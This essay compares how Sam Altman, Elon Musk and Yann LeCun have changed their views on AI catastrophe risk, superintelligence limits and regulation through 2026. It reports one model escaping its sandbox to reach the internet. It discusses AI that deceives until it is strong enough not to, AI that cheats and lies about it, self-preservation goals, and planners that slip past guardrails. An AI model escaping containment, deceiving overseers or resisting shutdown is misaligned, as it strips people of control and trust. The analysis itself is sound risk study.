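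These forecasts are for different things, and Altman was surer of some than others, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Still, his last forecast is for a stronger system than his May 2025 forecast, at about the same date. In December 2024 he expected a long interval between AGI and superintelligence. By February 2026 his forecasts left almost no interval, which removed much of the time society was supposed to have to adapt.

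He was still reassuring in April. In *Our principles* (2026) he recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and called this "a misplaced worry". That worry had led the company to release models gradually, which he considered one of its most important discoveries. But he also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He could imagine temporarily giving users less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

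GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so its harmless release is weak evidence about the safety of a model that can break into computer systems. Gradual release works well when small failures come before large ones and people can repair the damage. It helps less with the danger Yudkowsky stresses, that a system may behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

Over the summer, Altman talked more about people losing power to other people. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would control AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "society and the model will evolve together."

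### Autumn 2026

Altman's tone changed in September, when he told Axios that AI models were surpassing people in many abilities and developing faster than anyone could anticipate. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said. The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and wanted outside evaluators to be able to check the safety of companies' models, according to Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026). He also asked the UN Security Council to back shared standards for the most advanced models.

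OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month after one escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the internet. Altman cited the pause two months later when he called for limits (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). After the release of a new model, Astra, OpenAI also cited early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and wanted shared standards for when development should "slow or stop".

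By November, loss of control had become his main subject. On November 18 he told the New York Times that control of the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that he and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed over the risks and the safeguards.

On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence"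 than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", because of its value for science, medicine and defence against hackers.

Altman and Brockman's reason for the limits went beyond anything in Altman's earlier essays. *The Gentle Singularity* had presented solving alignment as the step that would make it safe to spread superintelligence widely. Now he and Brockman argued that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Geoffrey Hinton likewise expects that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control. If Altman is right, solving alignment wouldn't be enough, and somebody would also have to decide how intelligent AI should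 be allowed to become.

### Measuring the limit

A limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

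(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

If a model reads a four-word sentence and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

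Perplexity is useful for tracking progress because it is easy to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power. It is less suited to setting a limit "relative to people". *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text less well than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI passed human ability before ChatGPT, yet nobody thinks GPT-3 was a superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would therefore have to choose a threshold by other means and then translate it into a perplexity.

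A company could also build a more dangerous model without lowering its perplexity. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models by trial and error to reason and act, which need not make them better at predicting text. Perplexity also depends on the test passage, and a model that has memorised the passage will score better than its general ability warrants. OpenAI wanted to use other tests alongside perplexity, partly to deal with problems like these.

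OpenAI proposed basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is closer to the actual worry, since a model is easier to stop if people can follow its actions. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

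### Whether Altman has been consistent

The best case for Altman is that he always meant to move quickly while the models were weak and slow down as they approached superintelligence, and that he described this plan in advance. In February 2023 he wrote that the leading developers might one day have to limit their growth in computing power. Three months later he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a cap on the yearly growth of AI's abilities, which resembles the limits of November 2026. He told Cowen that most systems needed no oversight but that an agent capable of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts might. In April 2026 he expected pauses to solve safety problems. On this reading, his optimism about GPT-4 and his alarm about the models of late 2026 are parts of the same policy.

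Circumstances did change in the way this reading requires. In 2026 OpenAI's models became much more capable, one of them escaped its sandbox, and AI began to speed up the research that produces its successors. OpenAI also paused training in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", and the pause is better evidence that its concern was sincere than another essay would have been.

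Altman's change of position on licences is harder to explain this way. In May 2023 he wanted an agency to license the most powerful systems, and thought it conceivable that AI would be better than most experts within ten years. In May 2025 he expected AGI within four years and called prior approval disastrous. If licences are meant for very powerful systems, and governments take years to set up an agency, expecting such systems sooner should have made him keener to start. He could have opposed approval for most models while still supporting it for the most powerful ones, but his prepared testimony in 2025 didn't mention such an exception.

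Competition with China doesn't fully explain the reversal either. When Graham raised China in 2023, Altman answered that the controls needed to "have global effect", not that the United States should forgo them. The change by 2025 was partly in the audience. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's observation that senators discussed how to rein AI in under President Biden and how to build it out under President Trump. The post includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Some critics go further and treat his warnings as marketing too.

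OpenAI's conduct has also been less cautious than Altman's warnings. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed OpenAI's latest policy ideas as a real improvement. But he told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI executives were also behind lobbying by Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies.

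Altman's position on regulation has since moved partway back. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on state laws such as California's SB 53, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The November proposal is stricter, because a company would have to prove its safeguards before going further. It is still weaker than what he told Graham he wanted in 2023, an agency that could shut a company down.

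## Elon Musk: a constant 10 to 20 percent and a changed response to it

Unlike Sam Altman, Elon Musk is willing to put a number on the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Since March 2024 his estimate has stayed between 10% and 20%. He used to treat the danger as a reason to slow AI down, but he now describes much the same odds as grounds for optimism.

Musk told a symposium at MIT in October 2014, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He called AI possibly the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and asked for international regulation (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). The same year, according to The Next Web, he expected something "seriously dangerous" to happen within five years, or ten at most.

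Musk invested in the British AI company DeepMind before Google bought it, and said he did so to keep an eye on the field rather than to make money (Fortune, 2017). He helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he didn't trust Google with the technology. In April 2026, he told a jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk said that Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and called him this when he raised the risks.

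Musk's estimate has been constant only since 2024. His most pessimistic one dates from November 2017, when he told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that there was "maybe" a 5 to 10% chance of making AI safe, as The Independent reported. If failure meant catastrophe, the risk was at least 90%, or odds of nine to one. By 2024 those odds would have fallen at least 36-fold, to no more than one to four, or 20%. But an unsafe AI needn't destroy humanity, and Musk was addressing people building implants that he considered a way to make AI safer.

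His fatalism also predates ChatGPT. In September 2018 he told Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it, and had even spoken to President Obama, but nobody listened. He said AI could be terrible or great, but "we will not control it" (TimesLIVE, *Don't blame the dagga*, 2018). He also told Rogan he would rather be "optimistic and wrong, than pessimistic and right" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*).

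### The numbers since 2024

| When and where | The bad outcome | The rest of the message |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | "About 10% or 20%" that AI ends humanity | The likely benefits are worth the risk |
| October 2024, Riyadh | 10 to 20% that AI "goes bad" | 80 to 90% chance of a good outcome |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | "Only a 20% chance of annihilation" | 80% chance of a good outcome |
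| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | 20%, "maybe 10%", within five to ten years | Not reported |
| July 2026, The Economist | "Not zero" | "Look on the bright side" |
| September 2026, Chinese state television | 10% risk of being replaced | 90% chance of prosperity |

At the Abundance Summit, Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate. Kashmir Reader's *Elon Musk says there could be around 20 pc chances* noted that Musk didn't explain how he reached the number. Hinton defers to his colleagues' opinions in his public estimate, so Musk's agreement adds little independent evidence.

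In Riyadh he still called AI a "significant existential threat", according to Protothema's *Shocking statement from Musk*, though he said a good outcome was more likely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out that he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI, at the time. In the Rogan interview four months later, he put the chance of annihilation at "only" 20%. The same estimate can sound encouraging when stated as an 80% chance of a good outcome and alarming when stated as a 20% chance of annihilation.

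Musk's answer to Cruz, quoted in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, is the only one that specifies a time period. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is a yearly risk of about 1%, and 20% over five years is about 4.4%, so his range covers a fourfold difference in yearly risk. The period has also moved from 2024 at the latest ("ten years at most", in 2014) to between 2030 and 2035 ("five to ten years", in 2025).

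In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, reminded Musk of his 10 to 20% estimate and asked whether he still believed it. According to the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he replied that "in the long run, we're all dead" and talked about the heat death of the universe. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* nevertheless reported the 10 to 20% as Musk's assessment in that interview.

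He gave percentages again on 23 September, when 央视财经 (2026), the financial channel of Chinese state television, asked what life would be like with a billion humanoid robots. He chose to focus on the 90% chance of a prosperous future, but said nobody should ignore the 10% risk of being "replaced" (被替代). He probably didn't mean unemployment, because robots do nearly all the work in his good future too. If he meant the end of humanity, 10% is the bottom of his earlier range. But "replaced" could also mean something milder, so the figure is weak evidence that he lowered his estimate.

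### The same future, described differently

Musk tends to divide possible futures into good and bad. At the trial he said he wanted an outcome like Star Trek rather than The Terminator. The 80 to 90 percent he assigns to good outcomes must therefore include some futures that other people would call disasters.

Musk told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees would be unlikely to control beings much cleverer than they are. If doom includes loss of control, his p(doom) is above 50%, though he puts the chance of annihilation at only 10 to 20%. Altman, by contrast, calls handing over control a "terrible idea".

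Musk has expected humans to lose control of AI since at least 2018, but he has become more comfortable with the idea. Minton Beddoes reminded him that about ten years earlier he had described rapid self-improvement by AI as terrifying and said people would be pet Labradors "at the best". He answered, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best guide to a future with AI. In the novels, vastly intelligent machines run a rich and peaceful civilisation. When she objected that the humans in them had little agency, he said they had it "in their small way".

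Musk may also now rank AI lower among the dangers he sees. In February 2026 the podcaster Patel asked him how a Mars colony would protect humanity if AI was the main risk and would travel there too. Musk said he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about. Two months later he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had "extreme concerns over AI", which "could also kill us all", according to CNN's *Elon Musk testifies in a case* (2026). He was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, so describing AI as dangerous helped his case. The judge eventually said of the jury, "They got it. It's enough," and stopped the discussion of extinction, SFist (2026) reported.

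### From a pause to joining the race

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4, and the same year he founded xAI to build such models. *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (Chinook Observer, 2023) reports that he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, the day after discussing his fears in an interview with Joe Rogan. He now plays down the letter, telling The Economist that he was one of about 500 signatories.

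He is taking part mainly because he thinks nobody can stop AI. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said. He cited his own record as evidence. He had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, which he considered the current leader, so he had sped AI up without meaning to. Since every option seemed to lead to faster AI, he could either "be sad about it" or "join the club".

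This shows that Musk couldn't stop AI by founding a rival company, but it leaves open whether governments and companies could stop it together. It is also an awkward argument for founding xAI, since the last company he started to make AI safer intensified the race.

Whether joining helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, whoever builds it. Then xAI enters with a one-in-five chance of being first and a design that is half as dangerous. The total risk falls to

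0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%.

But if the extra competition makes the other companies less careful and raises the risk from their systems to 23%, the total becomes 2% + 18.4% = 20.4%, which is higher than if xAI had stayed out. The break-even point is 22.5%, so a small loss of caution at the other companies would cancel the benefit.

Musk admitted in September 2026 that his latest model, Grok 4.7, was weaker than Anthropic's newest and that he expected to catch up with the leaders the following year. A company that is behind is less likely to be first, but it can still pressure the others. It is also doubtful that xAI's systems are safer. Fortune (2025) wrote that Musk had put speed ahead of safety there. At the trial he tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the evidence, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

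Musk also told The Economist that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can stop AI, and his own numbers don't establish it. An 80% chance makes abundance the most likely outcome, but a 20% chance of annihilation still makes the gamble a bad one if annihilation is more than four times as bad as abundance is good. A temporary pause, like the one he had supported, would also only delay the abundance.

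Musk now wants companies to check one another instead of pausing. The leading developers, including Chinese ones, would talk every few weeks and give competitors a week or two to test a new model before release. If the competitors found a serious danger and the developer ignored it, they would alert the American or Chinese government. Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't want governments to do the reviewing. He thought rivals understood the technology better than officials and would be glad to expose each other's mistakes. As an example, he said Amazon had alerted the White House to the hacking risks of Anthropic's Mythos model.

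Competitors have a reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. Two weeks of tests could reveal that a model is good at hacking, but they would be much less useful for detecting the danger that worries Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well.

### Would a curious AI keep people?

If people can't control a superintelligence, its values matter a great deal. Musk proposes making it truth-seeking and curious, which he told The Economist was the most important thing for AI safety. He told Patel that an AI with xAI's mission to "understand the universe" would have to be curious and believe true things, because nobody can understand the universe while deluded. He argued that it would also want to know how humanity develops, and would prefer a universe with people in it because people are more interesting than rocks.

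Musk added that by killing everyone, the machine would gain only the material for a few more robots, nearly identical to those it already had, and would lose all the information that humanity might have produced. This part of the argument is somewhat persuasive, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a civilisation spread through the solar system could leave Earth alone while giving up almost none of that light. However, a new superintelligence would start on Earth, where Yudkowsky's reasons for it to remove people would still apply.

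Patel objected that people are curious too, yet they haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but made protected zones for them instead. This is little comfort, since chimpanzees are still endangered and laboratories used them for decades in medical experiments, many of which were motivated by curiosity.

Being interested in something is different from caring about its welfare. A biologist who finds mice fascinating may breed them in cages and give them cancer. A machine trying to understand people might learn more from a famine than from a prosperous town, and it would get cleaner results if its subjects couldn't leave. It might also need only a few thousand people, so everyone else could die without much loss to its research, and Musk's prediction that it would keep humanity would still be correct.

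People also may not be the most interesting thing a superintelligence could make from the available matter. Musk expected robots to do most of the work of colonising the galaxy, and Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, so people would add something even to a galaxy full of robots. This gives the AI a reason to keep some people as part of a collection, but not to let them run their own lives.

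Truth-seeking has a similar gap, because someone can hold accurate beliefs about nature and still serve a terrible cause. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries. Musk said that scientists stuck in such a system needn't believe in it, but a scientist who privately disagrees can still build its weapons.

Patel also worried that an AI rewarded for solving problems might learn to cheat and lie about it. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. Physical tests can expose an AI's mistakes about physics, but an AI that understands rockets perfectly can still lie about what it plans to do with them. Musk's main fear was that developers would force AI to say things it didn't believe, which he thought could drive it insane. Avoiding that would remove one cause of deception but not the one Patel described.

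Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. In July he also said developers should make sure that AI "cares about humanity" and wants people to be happy. That is a better goal, and close to Hinton's idea of maternal instincts. But if developers have to instil care separately, the protection comes from that care rather than from curiosity.

They would also need to know how to instil either one. In July 2025 Grok attacked Jews on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", Fortune reported. The episode shows that xAI couldn't yet make a much weaker system behave reliably, though one episode doesn't prove that the approach is hopeless.

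### What changed his tone

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he had changed his view. He said that the risk was "not zero" but that he had reached a "philosophical conclusion" to look on the bright side, because he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. "Let's enjoy the ride," he said. He cited no experiment, safety technique or property of recent models that made catastrophe less likely, and faster progress toward superintelligence is not evidence that it will be kind.

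The closest Musk came to offering evidence of safety was saying that everyone he had met at Anthropic seemed well-intentioned and that nobody there had set off his "evil detector", though he warned against complacency. Good intentions might make a company more careful, but Musk says he had good intentions when he founded OpenAI, and doing so still sped up the AI race.

Musk's mood also varies too much to be a reliable guide to his beliefs. He said AI could take him from exhilaration to terror in a single day. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his optimism was convenient for his businesses. In August, Royle (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Musk had "consistently painted a utopian picture" of AI. Less than four months earlier, Musk had told a jury that AI could kill everyone.

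When Minton Beddoes said she found the evolution of AI mind-blowing, Musk replied that it was "pretty much happening as I thought it would". Someone whose expectations have come true has little reason to change a probability, which fits his steady 10 to 20%. His new cheerfulness therefore seems to be a choice about how to live with that risk.

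## Yann LeCun: steady dismissal on partly changed grounds

In June 2023, Yann LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal it was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. By May 2026 he also thought the warnings did harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him describing high school students who are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction.

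In another Fortune interview, published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase is about the year's rogue-agent incidents, which he blamed on badly designed test environments. He also attacked the motives of Dario Amodei and the effective altruists who work on AI safety.

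His conclusion has stayed the same for more than three years, though he now expects human-level AI somewhat sooner and credits language models with more ability than he did before.

### The figure of under 0.01%

Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put LeCun at or near the bottom, with "<0.01%", but it isn't clear that he ever gave that number. TechRadar printed it in April 2024 without quoting him or naming an interview, and referred readers to a list for other people's estimates. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, explains his entry in its *List of p(doom) values* as "less likely than an asteroid". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes the figure from PauseAI but elsewhere gives LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%".

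Somebody probably converted LeCun's comparison into the percentage on the lists, but the two don't match. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next hundred years at about one in a million, or 0.0001%. That is a hundred times lower than the figure on the lists.

In 2023 LeCun argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter and called a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human ability within a very short time, "utterly impossible". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a LessWrong post about the argument, asked whether LeCun had ever put the overall risk below even 0.1%. The commenter thought his view was closer to the position that the problem looks manageable, so developers should push ahead and reconsider if things look bleak.

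In September 2026 Axios reported a looser comparison from LeCun, who said that any guess was a wild one but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If a full-scale nuclear war has a 1% chance this century, "a lot less likely" could still mean 0.1%, or a thousand times the risk from asteroids. He probably picked both comparisons to express contempt for the idea, so the change is poor evidence that he raised his estimate.

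### Why he isn't worried

LeCun thinks language models lack most of what an intelligent being needs. They learn from text, which leaves out much of what a small child knows about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it still weakens Hinton's suggestion that the models are better learners than the brain.

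At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun offered robots as evidence. He said that no robot can do everything a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes his conclusion that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world does not.

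He has also long said that language models lack lasting memory and the ability to plan. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless engineers give it a store of notes. It produces one word after another without first working out where a course of action would lead. To take over the world, an AI would need to understand it, remember its actions over months and plan far ahead. LeCun said in Seoul that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and he called a takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

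He also doesn't expect machines to want power, even if they become much more capable. In 2023 he told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. People compete for rank because their ancestors lived in groups where rank brought food and mates. LeCun has pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly live alone and show little interest in dominating one another. Machines have no such history, so he thinks they would want to dominate only if somebody designed them to.

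Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky all reply that a machine doesn't need an instinct for power to seek control, because control is useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio read in 2019, made the same point to LeCun that year in a public Facebook debate, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Bengio joined the debate and asked LeCun for his answer.

LeCun answered that the robot's reason to stay switched on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought only an extremely stupid designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add more safeguards whenever they saw unexpected behaviour.

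Unlike the coffee errand, many jobs that companies want AI to do are never finished. Sam Altman, for example, has said he wants an AI to run OpenAI. For jobs like that, LeCun's answer depends on the safeguards, and he has designed a kind of AI around them.

### The machine he wants to build

LeCun described the design in a long paper in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build it at AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes as a Paris company making world models for industry. A world model is the part of an AI that predicts what will happen next. Given the present state of the world *s* and an action *a* that the machine is considering, it predicts the next state:

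sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

By feeding each prediction back into the model, the machine can imagine the result of a long series of actions before it takes any of them. It then scores each imagined future:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost.

The task cost is high if the machine hasn't done what its user asked. The guardrail cost is high if something forbidden happens, such as a person being injured. The machine searches for the plan with the lowest total cost.

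Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination in 10 seconds through a corridor where a toddler is playing, or in 25 seconds by going around. Its designers set a penalty of one point per second and 1,000 points for a collision. If its world model predicts a collision in the corridor, that route's penalty is 1,010 points and the detour's is 25, so the robot goes around. It doesn't need to be kind or to have seen a toddler in a corridor during training, but it does need to predict the collision. This is why LeCun said in Seoul that nobody can make sure a system is safe if it can't predict the consequences of its actions.

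The hard part is learning to predict. A system that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun's method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), makes a compact summary of what is happening now and another of what happens next, then learns to predict the second from the first. The summaries can leave out the leaves and keep an approaching car. If every scene had the same summary, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so the training method has to force different scenes to have different summaries.

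LeCun thinks his design would be easier to control than a language model because its goals would be separate from its knowledge. A language model learns its goals and restraints during training along with everything else, and an unusual request may get around those restraints. In LeCun's design, people would specify the objective and the guardrails, and the machine would have to check every plan against them before acting. In the version he described in a 2022 paper, learning couldn't alter the most basic objectives.

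Like Bengio's Scientist AI, the design relies on a predictor to rule out harmful actions, but LeCun's system is an agent from the start.

### Whether the guardrails would hold

Writing a penalty for collisions is fairly easy, but "don't harm people" is much harder, because the machine would need to recognise harm in its own summaries of the future. Somebody would have to train a harm detector on examples, and it would make mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous and gets past the detector. A machine that considered only one plan would almost never choose a dangerous one, but a machine that searches ten million will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if dangerous shortcuts get the job done faster. A more powerful planner searches more plans, so the same guardrail becomes weaker as the machine improves.

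LeCun could reply that engineers would find these mistakes while the machines were weak and add new terms to the guardrail cost. That would help with any mistake a weak machine can find, but a much stronger planner might find others, and by then it might be able to do serious damage.

LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on AI's existential risk in Toronto in June 2023. *Munk AI debate*, an essay about the event by a critic of LeCun, reports that LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about his research. He thought it could lead to human-level AI, but she expected it to fail too. Her argument against the risk relied on such machines being a long way off, while LeCun's relied on being able to control them.

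Neither Hinton nor Bengio seems to have published a detailed critique of the cost-based design, but both have objections that apply to it. The most direct is Bengio's concern about misuse. LeCun's guardrails might greatly reduce accidents, but anyone who controls the software could delete the guardrail cost. Many people would have that control if companies released their models openly, as LeCun has long argued they should. He has answered such worries by saying that well-meaning people will have better AI than criminals. That may often be true, but an attacker with a weaker system can still do great harm if the defence takes longer to organise.

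Bengio also doubts that people would choose all of a machine's goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that he fears machines with their own "preservation goals". LeCun would say that such machines have badly designed objectives. Bengio bases this fear mainly on systems trained to imitate people and then rewarded for success, which LeCun also wants to replace.

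Hinton objects to LeCun's confidence. In late 2023 he wrote on Twitter that LeCun, by calling the risk of a takeover minuscule, was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. Hinton had lowered his estimate from more than 50% to between 10% and 20% to account for the views of people like LeCun. If LeCun did the same for Hinton and Bengio, his overall estimate could hardly stay at 0.01%. For example, someone who gives 90% weight to an estimate of 0.01% and 10% weight to one of 20% ends up at about 2%. LeCun may think Hinton's reasoning deserves no weight, but he would then need to explain why someone with the same training and much the same evidence should be so unreliable.

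LeCun and Hinton are closer on the remedy. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He called for built-in drives such as empathy and submission to humans, and compared them to the instincts that animals evolved. But LeCun is much more confident than Hinton that such a machine would remain obedient.

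### Jet engines

In the 2023 BBC interview, LeCun compared the demand for a safety plan to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had built one. Engineers later built jet engines, found their faults and made them extremely reliable. In Seoul he went further, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually in many areas, so a superhuman AI couldn't suddenly appear and rule humanity.

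The comparison is persuasive on one point, that engineers usually learn how to make a machine safe by working on it. If governments in 1930 had demanded proof that jets would be safe, they would have stopped a technology that turned out well, because nobody could have supplied the proof.

However, an aircraft engine that fails kills at most the people on board and those below, and leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that got out of control would leave nobody alive to investigate. LeCun's answer depends on gradual progress. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, its failures should be small enough to survive and similar enough to the next generation's for engineers to learn from them. This works only if engineers can find and fix one generation's faults before companies release the next, and companies now release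 new models within months of each other.

Aircraft engines also became safe partly because regulators must certify a new type before it carries passengers, even if that delays the manufacturer. Hinton asks for much the same treatment of AI when he compares it to medicines. LeCun's reference to safety standards may be compatible with such a system, but 박 reports that in the same remarks LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development.

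### What he predicted about language models

| When | On the danger | On the technology |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "Preposterously ridiculous" | Human-level AI is years if not decades away |
| October 2024 | "Complete B.S." | Human-level AI is several years if not a decade away, but today's language models won't lead to it |
| October 2026 | Takeover is science fiction | AI only replays stored knowledge, except in mathematics and software |

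LeCun gave his 2024 forecast in reply to Altman, who had just written that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". LeCun calculated that this meant six to nine years and said that he and Altman didn't really disagree, though he thought it could take much longer. He has never given a precise date, so his shift from "decades" to "a decade" is modest, but it does bring his forecast a good deal closer.

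Some of LeCun's claims about language models were specific enough to check. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everybody knows an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought no text explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer such questions. Text evidently contains much more indirect information about physical objects than he thought. Still, describing what happens to an object is easier than picking it up, and his broader claim about robots has held up better. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that robots still struggled with household tasks.

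In a talk at New York University in March 2023, he argued that long answers from language models were bound to go wrong. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has about a 0.005% chance. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

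Reasoning models have since contradicted this formula, usually getting more answers right when they write at greater length. The formula wrongly treats every error as permanent. If a model with the same error rate corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, only one word in a million is an uncorrected error, and a 10,000-word answer has a 99% chance of being correct. These models still write one word at a time, which is the feature LeCun blamed, though he could say that training them by trial and error to check their own work is the redesign he asked for.

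LeCun's 2024 prediction that language models won't lead to human-level AI is still unresolved. The models have succeeded in software and mathematics, but he can still point to the lack of capable household robots. If "human-level" includes everything a person can do with their hands, his prediction could hold for years even as AI surpasses people at most computer work.

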